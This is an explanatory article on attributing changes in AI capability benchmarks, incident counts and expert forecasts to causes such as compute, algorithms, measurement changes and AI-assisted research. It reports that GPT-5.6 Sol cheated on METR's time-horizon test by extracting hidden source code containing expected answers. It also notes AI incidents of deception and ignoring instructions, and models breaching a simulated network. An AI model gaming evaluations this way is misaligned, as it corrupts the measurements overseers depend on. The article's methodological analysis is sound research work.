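# Attributing Changes in AI Risk Indicators and Expert Forecasts to Their Causes

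## What does it mean to attribute a change to a cause?

Attributing an observed change means dividing it among its possible causes. In 1957, Robert Solow split the growth of the American economy into contributions from labor, capital and an unexplained remainder. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) calls this kind of analysis a decomposition, and Solow's was an early example. Researchers now ask the same kind of question about artificial intelligence when scores on capability tests rise, counts of AI-related harm rise, or experts revise their forecasts. Proposed causes include more computing power, better algorithms, AI systems that help build their successors, and reworded survey questions. The choice of explanation matters because progress that comes from buying more chips should slow when chips run short, whereas progress that comes from AI doing AI research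 might speed itself up.

An indicator is a number that people track over time as a sign of AI capability or risk. A driver is anything that could have moved an indicator or a forecast. An attribution is a statement of how much of a change is due to each driver.

The AI company Anthropic's test scores are a current example of a changing capability measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining the company from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on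 one scale. The usual possible causes of such a rise are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), algorithmic progress (the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, including gains from better data) and the use of AI in the research itself.

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collects reports of AI systems that deceive their users or ignore instructions. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The rise could be due to more capable models, more users, or users who are more inclined to report what they see.

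Forecasts differ from risk indicators because a change in a forecast is a change in someone's opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel was asked a question it had first answered in the summer of 2025, so readers can see how its answers changed. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures, moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. Forecasts can change because of new evidence, a new forecasting model, a changed question or a different set of respondents. Several of these causes can act at once. For example, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines after changes to both the model and the evidence.

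### Level, growth and acceleration

Before dividing a change among its causes, an analyst has to specify whether it is in the indicator's level, its growth rate (how much it gains per year), or its acceleration (a rise in that growth rate), because a driver can explain most of one and none of another.

Suppose an index gained 10 points a year until last year and now gains 19, while training compute quadrupled every year throughout and each quadrupling adds 6 points. Compute then accounts for 6 points of the gain in every year, but for none of the 9 extra points, because it grew no faster than before. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. That claim concerns only the acceleration, so compute could still account for a large part of Anthropic's progress.

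Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use supplied about 80% of the acceleration. With the invented numbers above, 80% of the extra 9 points is 7.2 points, or 38% of the year's progress, so misreading the estimate as 80% of the progress would roughly double the contribution attributed to AI use.

A one-off jump is easy to mistake for faster growth. If the index gains its usual 10 points and a single unusual model adds another 10, the year's gain doubles, but the following year may bring 10 again. Todd raised this possibility about Anthropic's Mythos model in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mythos was a single data point, and the jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. Later data can settle the question. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards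 Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi grants that Anthropic's public models alone fit a one-off jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying growth rate, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

A driver sometimes causes both a one-off jump and faster growth. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined four capability metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best-performing description used separate trend lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But several other curves also fitted any single metric well, so the size of the growth effect remains uncertain.

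### Accounting splits and causal claims

"60% of the rise was due to compute" can mean either an accounting split or a causal attribution. An accounting split divides the change arithmetically into parts that add up to the whole. A causal attribution is a claim about how much smaller the change would have been if compute had not changed. Fortin and colleagues write that decompositions measure contributions "in an accounting sense" and may reveal little about the mechanism behind them.

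Their example is trade unions. An economist can take the wage gap between union and non-union workers, subtract the part that goes with differences in schooling or experience, and call the remainder the union effect. But average wages would not necessarily fall by that amount if unions vanished, because non-union employers would probably pay differently too. The non-union wages we observe are therefore a poor guide to what wages would be without unions.

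AI has close parallels. Developers often use a technique called distillation, which produces a small model with little compute by training it on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT model for 3% of the compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain from better methods if we count only the small model's own compute, but the small model would not exist without the large one.

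Splitting a change into parts shows what caused it only if the causal question is identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one answer. Fortin and colleagues complain that most papers on decomposition skip identification and go straight to estimating.

For example, the published incident count equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that reaches the Observatory. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* points out that the Observatory relies largely on what users choose to post on the social network X. If users posted one incident in a hundred in both June and July, incidents really did rise by 94%. But if they posted one in a hundred in June and one in fifty in July, the true number fell from 15,800 to 15,300. Both cases produce the same published figures, so choosing between them requires either an assumption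 that the posted share held steady or a second source of data. An incomplete count can still show the true percentage change, as long as users post the same share of incidents in both months.

### Compute times algorithms

The difference between splitting a change and explaining it is clearest when there are only two drivers. Researchers, including those at Epoch AI, often define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If both factors start at 1, and training compute grows to 4 while efficiency grows to 3, effective compute rises from 1 to 12, an increase of 11. How much of that increase is due to training compute?

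If we count the change in compute first, it raises effective compute from 1 to 4, a gain of 3, and the algorithms then raise it from 4 to 12, a gain of 8. If we count the algorithms first, they raise it from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, and compute then raises it from 3 to 12, a gain of 9. The gain attributed to compute is therefore 3 or 9, depending only on the order in which we count the changes.

Compute alone would have added 3 points and algorithms alone 2. The other 6 points exist only because both changed. Changing the drivers one at a time credits all 6 to whichever changes second, so the attribution depends on the order.

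| Rule | Compute | Algorithms | Joint part | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 3 | 8 | – | 27% |
| Algorithms first | 9 | 2 | – | 82% |
| Joint part kept separate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 27% |
| Shapley average | 6 | 5 | – | 55% |
| Logarithms | 6.1 | 4.9 | – | 56% |

The Shapley rule, which comes from the theory of how cooperating players should share a surplus, averages each driver's contribution over every possible order of the drivers. Compute gets (3 + 9) / 2 = 6 and algorithms get (8 + 2) / 2 = 5, so the joint part is split equally between them. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only this rule satisfies together: the contributions add up to the total; the order of the drivers doesn't matter; a driver that never affects the outcome gets zero; and the contributions to a sum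 of outcomes are the sums of the contributions to each. Epoch AI applied the rule to progress in image recognition in 2022, crediting roughly 45% to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

These properties concern fairness and bookkeeping, and the answer still depends on choices that have nothing to do with the facts. One is the baseline. If the baseline is a world with no compute and no algorithms, the product is zero until both are present, so the whole 12 is joint and each driver gets 6. Another is how finely the drivers are divided. If the threefold algorithmic gain is split into better data (1.5 times) and better model design (2 times), averaging over the six possible orders lowers compute's part from 6 to 5.75, although nothing about compute has changed. Guillermo Owen's extension of the rule, which treats data and design as one group, restores the 6.

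Logarithms avoid the relabeling problem by turning a product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 12 is 2.48, of which 1.39 comes from the factor 4 and 1.10 from the factor 3, or 56% and 44%. This rule assumes that equal multiplications count equally, so that a doubling from 1 to 2 matters as much as one from 6 to 12. That assumption is often reasonable for capability, since analysts commonly draw indices such as the ECI as straight lines against the logarithm of compute. The same split results if both drivers grow at constant percentage rates and each is credited with its part of every tiny step. If compute had instead made its whole jump in January and algorithms theirs in December, the same step-by-step method would attribute 3 to compute and 8 to algorithms.

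The near-agreement of the last two rows (55% and 56%) is not confirmation, because both rules start from the same four numbers, 1, 3, 4 and 12. Only the 1 and the 12 describe something that happened. The 4 stands for a model with the new compute and the old algorithms, and the 3 for one with the old compute and the new algorithms. Both come from the assumption that the drivers multiply. Epoch AI points out that we can't tell from records of existing models how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day.

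There is also evidence against the simple product. In small-scale experiments that Epoch AI discusses, replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer that underlies current language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, so the algorithmic gain grew with scale. With a mild version of this effect in the example, the new algorithms would be worth 1.5 times at the old compute and 3 times at the new. The start and end values would still be 1 and 12, so someone who saw only those values could not tell the two cases apart, but the Shapley parts would become 6.75 for compute and 4.25 for algorithms.

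### Four ways to go wrong

When two causes of a trend both grow steadily, the trend alone cannot show how much each contributed. Suppose an index gains 10 points every year while compute quadruples every year and developers improve their algorithms at a steady pace. Compute might contribute 8 points and algorithms 2, or the reverse. Any pair that sums to 10 fits perfectly, and another decade of the same pattern would not help. Comparing models from the same year that differ in compute could help, provided their developers had equally good algorithms and data. Epoch AI concedes that one of its earlier estimates relied on this assumption and that the assumption is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress might therefore be as much as nine times slower.

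**Drivers can cause one another.** More compute can lead to better algorithms, because developers need compute to run experiments and some ideas that look good in small trials fail in large ones. If algorithms would have improved only twofold instead of threefold without the fourfold rise in compute, effective compute would have reached 2 rather than 12, and the causal effect of the added compute would be 10 of the 11 points. Every row of the table gives compute less than this, because every accounting rule holds the algorithms' threefold gain fixed while it removes compute. Similarly, if AI helps to find a better algorithm, "due to AI" and "due to algorithms" describe the same gain at two points along one causal chain, and adding them would count it twice.

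**Omitted drivers.** When an account leaves out a driver, its effect is usually credited to the drivers that remain. Estimates of algorithmic progress are especially prone to this error, because analysts tend to infer it from the improvement that compute leaves unexplained, much as Solow inferred productivity. Epoch AI thinks better training data may account for most of what its field has called algorithmic progress. In forecasts, the omitted driver is often a change in the group's membership, a point that *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* makes about aggregates. Suppose five forecasters say 2035 and five say 2055, for an average of 2045. If two of the late group drop out, the average falls by two and a half years, even though nobody has changed their mind. Statisticians call this a composition effect.

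**A changed measuring instrument.** METR also publishes a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate. When METR added longer tasks to the test and removed flawed ones, its estimate of the pace of progress went up even though no model had changed. *METR Time Horizons* discusses this revision. An unchanged test can also mislead if developers concentrate on the kind of work it covers, which for the time horizon is mainly coding. The most direct check is to score the same models on the old and new versions of the test, which shows how much of a faster trend is due to the change in the test rather than to the models.

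## Did the trend change, or only the way it was measured?

METR could check this in January 2026 because it ran some of the same models on both versions of its time-horizon test. To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. It reports progress as a doubling time, the number of days the best models' horizon takes to double.

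For Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or estimated human time of another 53. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the test from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models.

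| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row means little, because METR did not rerun the earliest models and used those models' old scores in both columns. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by 21%, which means a 26% higher growth rate.

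Nearly all of that difference comes from the test rather than the choice of models, though METR had scores for 33 models on the old version and only 14 on the new. Its table gives both scores for seven models released since 2023. Fitting a line to the logarithms of their scores by release date gives a doubling time of about 174 days on the old version and 138 on the new, so the growth rate is again 26% higher on the new version. Scores for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The line is steeper because the early scores fell and the later ones rose. METR thinks the two versions measure slightly different things because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

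The change of test altered METR's estimate of how fast models improve, but it barely affected the evidence that improvement has accelerated. The growth rate since 2024 is 52% higher than the rate since 2023 on the old version of the test, and 48% higher on the new version. The fall in doubling time from 165 days (old version, since 2023) to 89 days (new version, since 2024) combines both effects. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of that fall is due to the new test and two thirds to the later starting date, whichever we count first.

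The effects of the new tasks and the new software are harder to separate. The model o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old tasks on Vivaria, 116 with the new tasks on Vivaria, and 119 with the new tasks on Inspect. Changing the tasks first therefore added 22 minutes, and then changing the software added 3. But o3's horizon was only 78 minutes with the old tasks on Inspect, so changing the software first lowered it by 16 minutes, and then changing the tasks raised it by 41. Much of this discrepancy is probably noise, as the 95% interval around the 94-minute estimate runs from about 50 to 170 minutes. METR looked at several models in this way and judged that the software had a relatively small effect.

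### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test saturates when models solve nearly everything in it. If the test is scored in percent, saturation makes progress look slower, because a model cannot score above 100. If the test is used to estimate a time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, saturation can instead make progress look faster. Locating that point requires failures on long tasks, and if there are hardly any, the estimate depends on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the tasks in the test.

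Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean no progress in those two months, and the upper end would mean more than three doublings. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

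The problem has since got worse. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test, in one case extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder gives the resulting horizon as anywhere from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating. Those figures are 4.6 doublings apart, so at 89 days per doubling, the scoring rule for one model can move the estimate by more than a year of progress. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

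Even the statistics can shift the numbers. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had affected its published horizons.

### Budgets, scaffolds and unreleased models

Evaluators also limit each attempt at a task, usually to a set number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's own time-horizon test, made of short cybersecurity tasks, allows 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased the horizon of the best current models (at 80% reliability) from roughly 2 hours to 14, and made the trend line for models from the past year about 60% steeper. The line became steeper because long tasks need more tokens. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models are ahead on those tasks.

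Raising the token limit helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same tools, prompts and budgets. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that evaluators already run with large budgets, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. Newer models generally beat older ones at the same large budget, so the progress is real, but its measured speed depends partly on the token limit.

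AISI keeps its low token limit so that it can compare models over time. That is reasonable, as long as readers understand that the resulting trend describes what models achieve with a fixed and fairly small number of tokens. A trend measured at 50 million tokens may be closer to what a well-funded attacker could do. Joining the two trends would be misleading. If an evaluator tested last year's models at the low limit and this year's at the high one, the change in limit alone could raise the measured time horizon from 2 hours to 14, almost three doublings. The temptation to mix limits has grown, since AISI found that models since November 2025 can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before.

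The same problem can arise with scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trial runs on a small set of tasks. This makes the test fairer to each model, but if scaffolds improve, some of the rise in the trend line will come from them rather than from the models.

The choice of models matters too. METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public, and it skips some models altogether. Developers meanwhile have stronger ones in-house, and a model can improve without changing its name. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

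Suppose a company always finishes its models six months before it releases them. A graph of its public models by release date will have the right slope but run six months late. If an analyst then adds the company's recent unreleased models, dated by completion, those points will sit six months ahead of the line, and the slope will rise even though the company's pace hasn't changed. For Anthropic, thezvi reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. That increase is convincing only if METR dated the older models the same way.

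### A jump with two candidate causes

In December 2026, AISI published a result in which a change in the models coincided with a fault in the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to obtain the administrator's password hash for the research part of the network, which is a scrambled form of the password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

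But AISI had misconfigured a router. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and so reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the machines on the outside. They still had no passwords, but they had skipped a stage of the attack.

Even if the router fault made the test easier than AISI thought, it probably doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Sol seems likely to have faced the same router, because the fault was in the simulated network itself. The newer models are much better at attacking the network when given a starting point inside it.

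Nobody has observed an Astra model facing a correctly configured router. The fault may have been essential or made no difference, and the published runs are consistent with both. The evidence that these models can break into a hardened network from outside is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they improved. AISI plans to run the next version with separate starting points outside and inside the network, which would supply the missing comparison.

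AISI had expected that no public model would complete Zero Energy in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Its review had not caught the router error, so the forecast was presumably about the network AISI meant to build. Because the models beat an easier one, the forecast may have missed by less than it seems.

A change from no successes to only successes also gives little idea of how much a model improved, because a small gain can carry it over a threshold. The security company Irregular ran more informative tests of the same models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, using attacks against real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any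 in the top category. That is a large gain, though well short of a change from never to always, and AISI's router did not contribute to it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as seeing no evidence that "this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". Zero Energy alone cannot show an acceleration, because that requires comparing at least two rates of progress. AISI's time horizons are better evidence. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a new trend.

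### A jump or a steeper slope?

The uncertainty is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose an index stands at 109 and has been gaining 3 points with each quarterly model release. In one scenario, the next model gets a one-off bonus of 6 points, and then the old pace resumes. In the other, there is no bonus, but every release from then on gains 6 points instead of 3.

| Release after the change | One-off bonus | Steeper slope |
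|---|---|---|
| 1st | 118 | 115 |
| 2nd | 121 | 121 |
| 3rd | 124 | 127 |
| 4th | 127 | 133 |
| 8th | 139 | 157 |

After two releases, the index is at 121 under both versions. If each score has a typical error of 3 points, the third release isn't enough to tell them apart. By the eighth release the gap is 18 points, or a year and a half of progress at the old pace, so a forecaster who picks the wrong version after six months will be far off after two years.

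If the typical error is 3 points, a slope estimated from three releases is uncertain by about 4 points per release in either direction, which is too much to distinguish a slope of 3 from a slope of 6. The uncertainty falls to about 2 points with five releases and about 1 with eight. At one release a quarter, an analyst would need more than a year of data to be reasonably confident that the slope had doubled, and longer if it had risen by less.

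AISI recalculated its 4.7-month estimate, leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single older model produced the trend. This check cannot determine whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reflect a one-time jump or a new slope, because two points above the trend line fit both explanations equally well.

A single company's graph can also bend upward because the company is catching up with its rivals, without any change at the frontier of the field. Todd points out that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI before Mythos, so it may simply have been catching up.

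### How Epoch AI tested for a break

An analyst with a longer run of data can compare whole curves. The Epoch AI study that found acceleration in three of four metrics used results that mostly began in 2023. The metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (version 1.1), and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics tests and the other from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

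Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which could differ in height and slope. A third was a line that could have one kink if the data justified it. The other five all bend upward. The mildest steepens very gently, and the most extreme is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date.

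Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later data, rather than by how closely it fit all the points. A quadratic curve can always fit the data at least as well as a straight line, because a straight line is a quadratic with its bend set to zero, but the closer fit may only reflect noise. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far off they were for later models. It then added the next model to the data, refitted every curve, and repeated this to the end of the series. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff.

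Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only models that set a new record and one that filled in daily values between releases. The daily values address the problem that a company can seem to be moving faster when it only splits the same progress among more frequent releases. Epoch AI also dropped individual models, or stretches of the daily data, to check whether a different curve would then be the best. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data.

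The two separate lines predicted best across the three metrics that accelerated, while a single straight line did best for WeirdML V2.

The evidence against constant progress looks solid for the three accelerating metrics, since several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well. But the metrics are not three independent confirmations, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The evidence that two separate lines predict best is weaker. Epoch AI published the study in April 2026, when reasoning models were already widely known to have been important, so the dividing line may have been drawn with hindsight. Testing on later data guards against overly flexible curves, but not against this problem. Curves that predict about equally well over six months can also disagree enormously over several years, as a hyperbola and a pair of straight lines do.

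### From the date of a break to its cause

The faster trend on the ECI may have started too early for reasoning models to have caused it, although Epoch AI's analysis makes them look like the obvious cause. Todd reports that Epoch AI places the start of the faster trend in early 2024, and reasoning models did not emerge until late 2024.

The difficulty may come from the dating method. Suppose that in late 2024 the index in the earlier example jumped by 6 points and its slope doubled from 3 points a quarter to 6. An analyst who fits two lines that have to meet at a kink can't represent the jump. If the steeper line is extended backward from the break, its 6-point lead over the old line shrinks by 3 points each quarter, so the lines meet two quarters too early. Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models, a pattern that would push an estimated kink back toward early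 2024. The early date therefore doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, but a date that uncertain is also little evidence that they were.

The more serious problem is that several things changed at about the same time. Epoch AI names three: developers let models use more computing power while answering, they relied more heavily on reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers) after the initial training, and models began to write out their reasoning. The term "reasoning models" covers all three changes, but they have different implications for the future. If the speed-up came from multiplying the computing power used for reinforcement learning, it should fade once that training takes up a large share of the total, because computing power for reinforcement learning can then grow no faster than the total does. If the speed-up came from models reasoning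 for longer, whether it continues depends on what users are willing to pay per task.

Developers also concentrated on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Evaluators also changed their methods. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the usual token budget for FrontierMath, one of the tests in Epoch AI's mathematics index, rose from 100,000 to 1 million. If older models kept scores from the smaller budget, some of the acceleration in that index is due to the larger budget. This could not explain the whole result, because METR's time horizons accelerated similarly on both versions of its test.

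Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which helps distinguish between some of these explanations. The test gives a model five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, a setting that Epoch AI says developers' recent training has not focused on. If the ability to reason at length were enough to speed up progress on any task, progress should have sped up here too. The result therefore favors targeted training, or the freedom to keep trying and checking, over reasoning alone as the explanation. But this evidence is weak, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change in the trend.

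Comparing reasoning models with other models released in the same months would give better evidence than the date of a break in the trend, because anything that affected the whole field at that time would affect both groups. However, the reasoning models would also differ from the others in their training and in the computing power they use to answer, so the comparison could show that reasoning and these other differences together mattered, but not which of them did.

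## How is capability growth divided between compute and algorithms?

Early reasoning models matched older models on some science and mathematics tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites. Such a reduction counts as algorithmic progress, but researchers can measure it this way only when two models reach the same score, and the newest models usually score higher than all earlier ones. Researchers therefore fit an equation to many past models to divide the whole field's growth between compute and algorithms.

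### The standard equation

The starting point is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size and the amount of text in its training. Performance here means the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a well-known scaling law and added calendar time. In slightly simplified notation, their equation is:

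L = L<sub>0</sub> + a / (N·e<sup>rt</sup>)<sup>p</sup> + b / (D·e<sup>st</sup>)<sup>q</sup>

- L is the loss, and L<sub>0</sub> is the part of it that no amount of training can remove.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- a and b are constants that set the size of the two errors, one from having a finite model and one from having finite data.
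- p and q say how quickly those errors shrink as the model and the dataset grow.
- t is the number of years since a reference date.
- r and s are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data.

N·e<sup>rt</sup> is the effective number of parameters, meaning the number a developer would have needed at the reference date to do equally well. D·e<sup>st</sup> is the effective amount of data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so better algorithms raise effective compute at the rate r + s, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (r + s) years. For example, if parameter efficiency doubles every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, the compute needed halves every 8 months.

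The estimated split between compute and algorithms comes from two comparisons. Comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows how much extra resources reduce loss, and comparing models of similar size from different years shows how much loss fell without extra resources. Dividing the second effect by the first converts the fall in loss into an equivalent amount of compute, so an error in either one changes the estimated rate of progress.

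Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, fitted a scaling law to data from more than a hundred image-recognition models. They found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months). An earlier study by Hernandez and Brown found that newer methods needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that this kind of result can vary about tenfold with the chosen target. The gain from new methods looks small for an easy target, which an old method can reach with a little more compute, and enormous for a hard one, which the old method might never reach. Fitting an equation avoids choosing a target, but, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out, it requires much more data and a scaling law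 that is unlikely to be exactly right.

Ho and colleagues collected over 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023, all on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months in the published version. This means it fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64.

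Extrapolating the central rate over 2014 to 2023 gives algorithmic progress equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied slightly under two thirds of the combined growth. A Shapley calculation on the loss itself attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute. Ho and colleagues warn that they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, so the 22,000-fold figure comes from multiplying many smaller gains.

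### Newer and faster estimates

Loss on Wikipedia text says little about whether a model can write software. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore repeated the exercise with the capability scale behind the ECI. They placed 179 models on that scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, without using the models' dates or training compute. They then assumed a simple relationship:

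C = k·ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained each family at several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

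These numbers also give an accounting split of the leading models' gain of about 0.55 units a year, with about 54% from algorithms and 46% from compute. The compute share is equivalent to compute growing about 4.5 times a year, which fits other estimates of 4 to 5 times. But the split depends heavily on k. The three families taken separately give 5, 4 and 20 times a year. The last, from Llama 3.1, would raise the algorithms' share to 73%. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

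*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizons in the same way and estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year (95% interval roughly 2 to 37). Together with the paper's estimate of how compute affects the time horizon and the seven-month doubling time in METR's older data, this rate implies an almost even split too. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a much higher figure, based on how quickly later models reproduce a capability with less compute.

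| Estimate | Measure | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Capability scale behind the ECI | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up on benchmarks | 20× | 2× to 200× |
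| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), 2026 | Judgment from all the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The last two rows are personal judgments. Anson Ho, who led both studies listed under his name, made the last one in February 2026. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, has no newer overall estimate. Ho's estimate is higher than most of the others partly because it includes post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. He says his guess might change from day to day.

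Ho's first doubt about the estimates is that they rest on too little data. Each model in a dataset needs a known release date, capability score and training compute figure, and the compute figure is often missing. With few models, one unusual pair can dominate the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold improvement were repeated every month, the improvement over a year would be 5<sup>12</sup>-fold, or about 240 million-fold. Training aimed at the benchmarks may also inflate the estimates.

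As well as these fits, a comparison of two models supports the case for rapid progress. The small open model gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, although OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train each. Ho calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from this comparison. It therefore seems fair to say that algorithms improve several times a year, but the evidence is too weak to choose between 3 and 10. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, algorithms account for 42% of the growth at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one.

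### Compute and calendar time rise together

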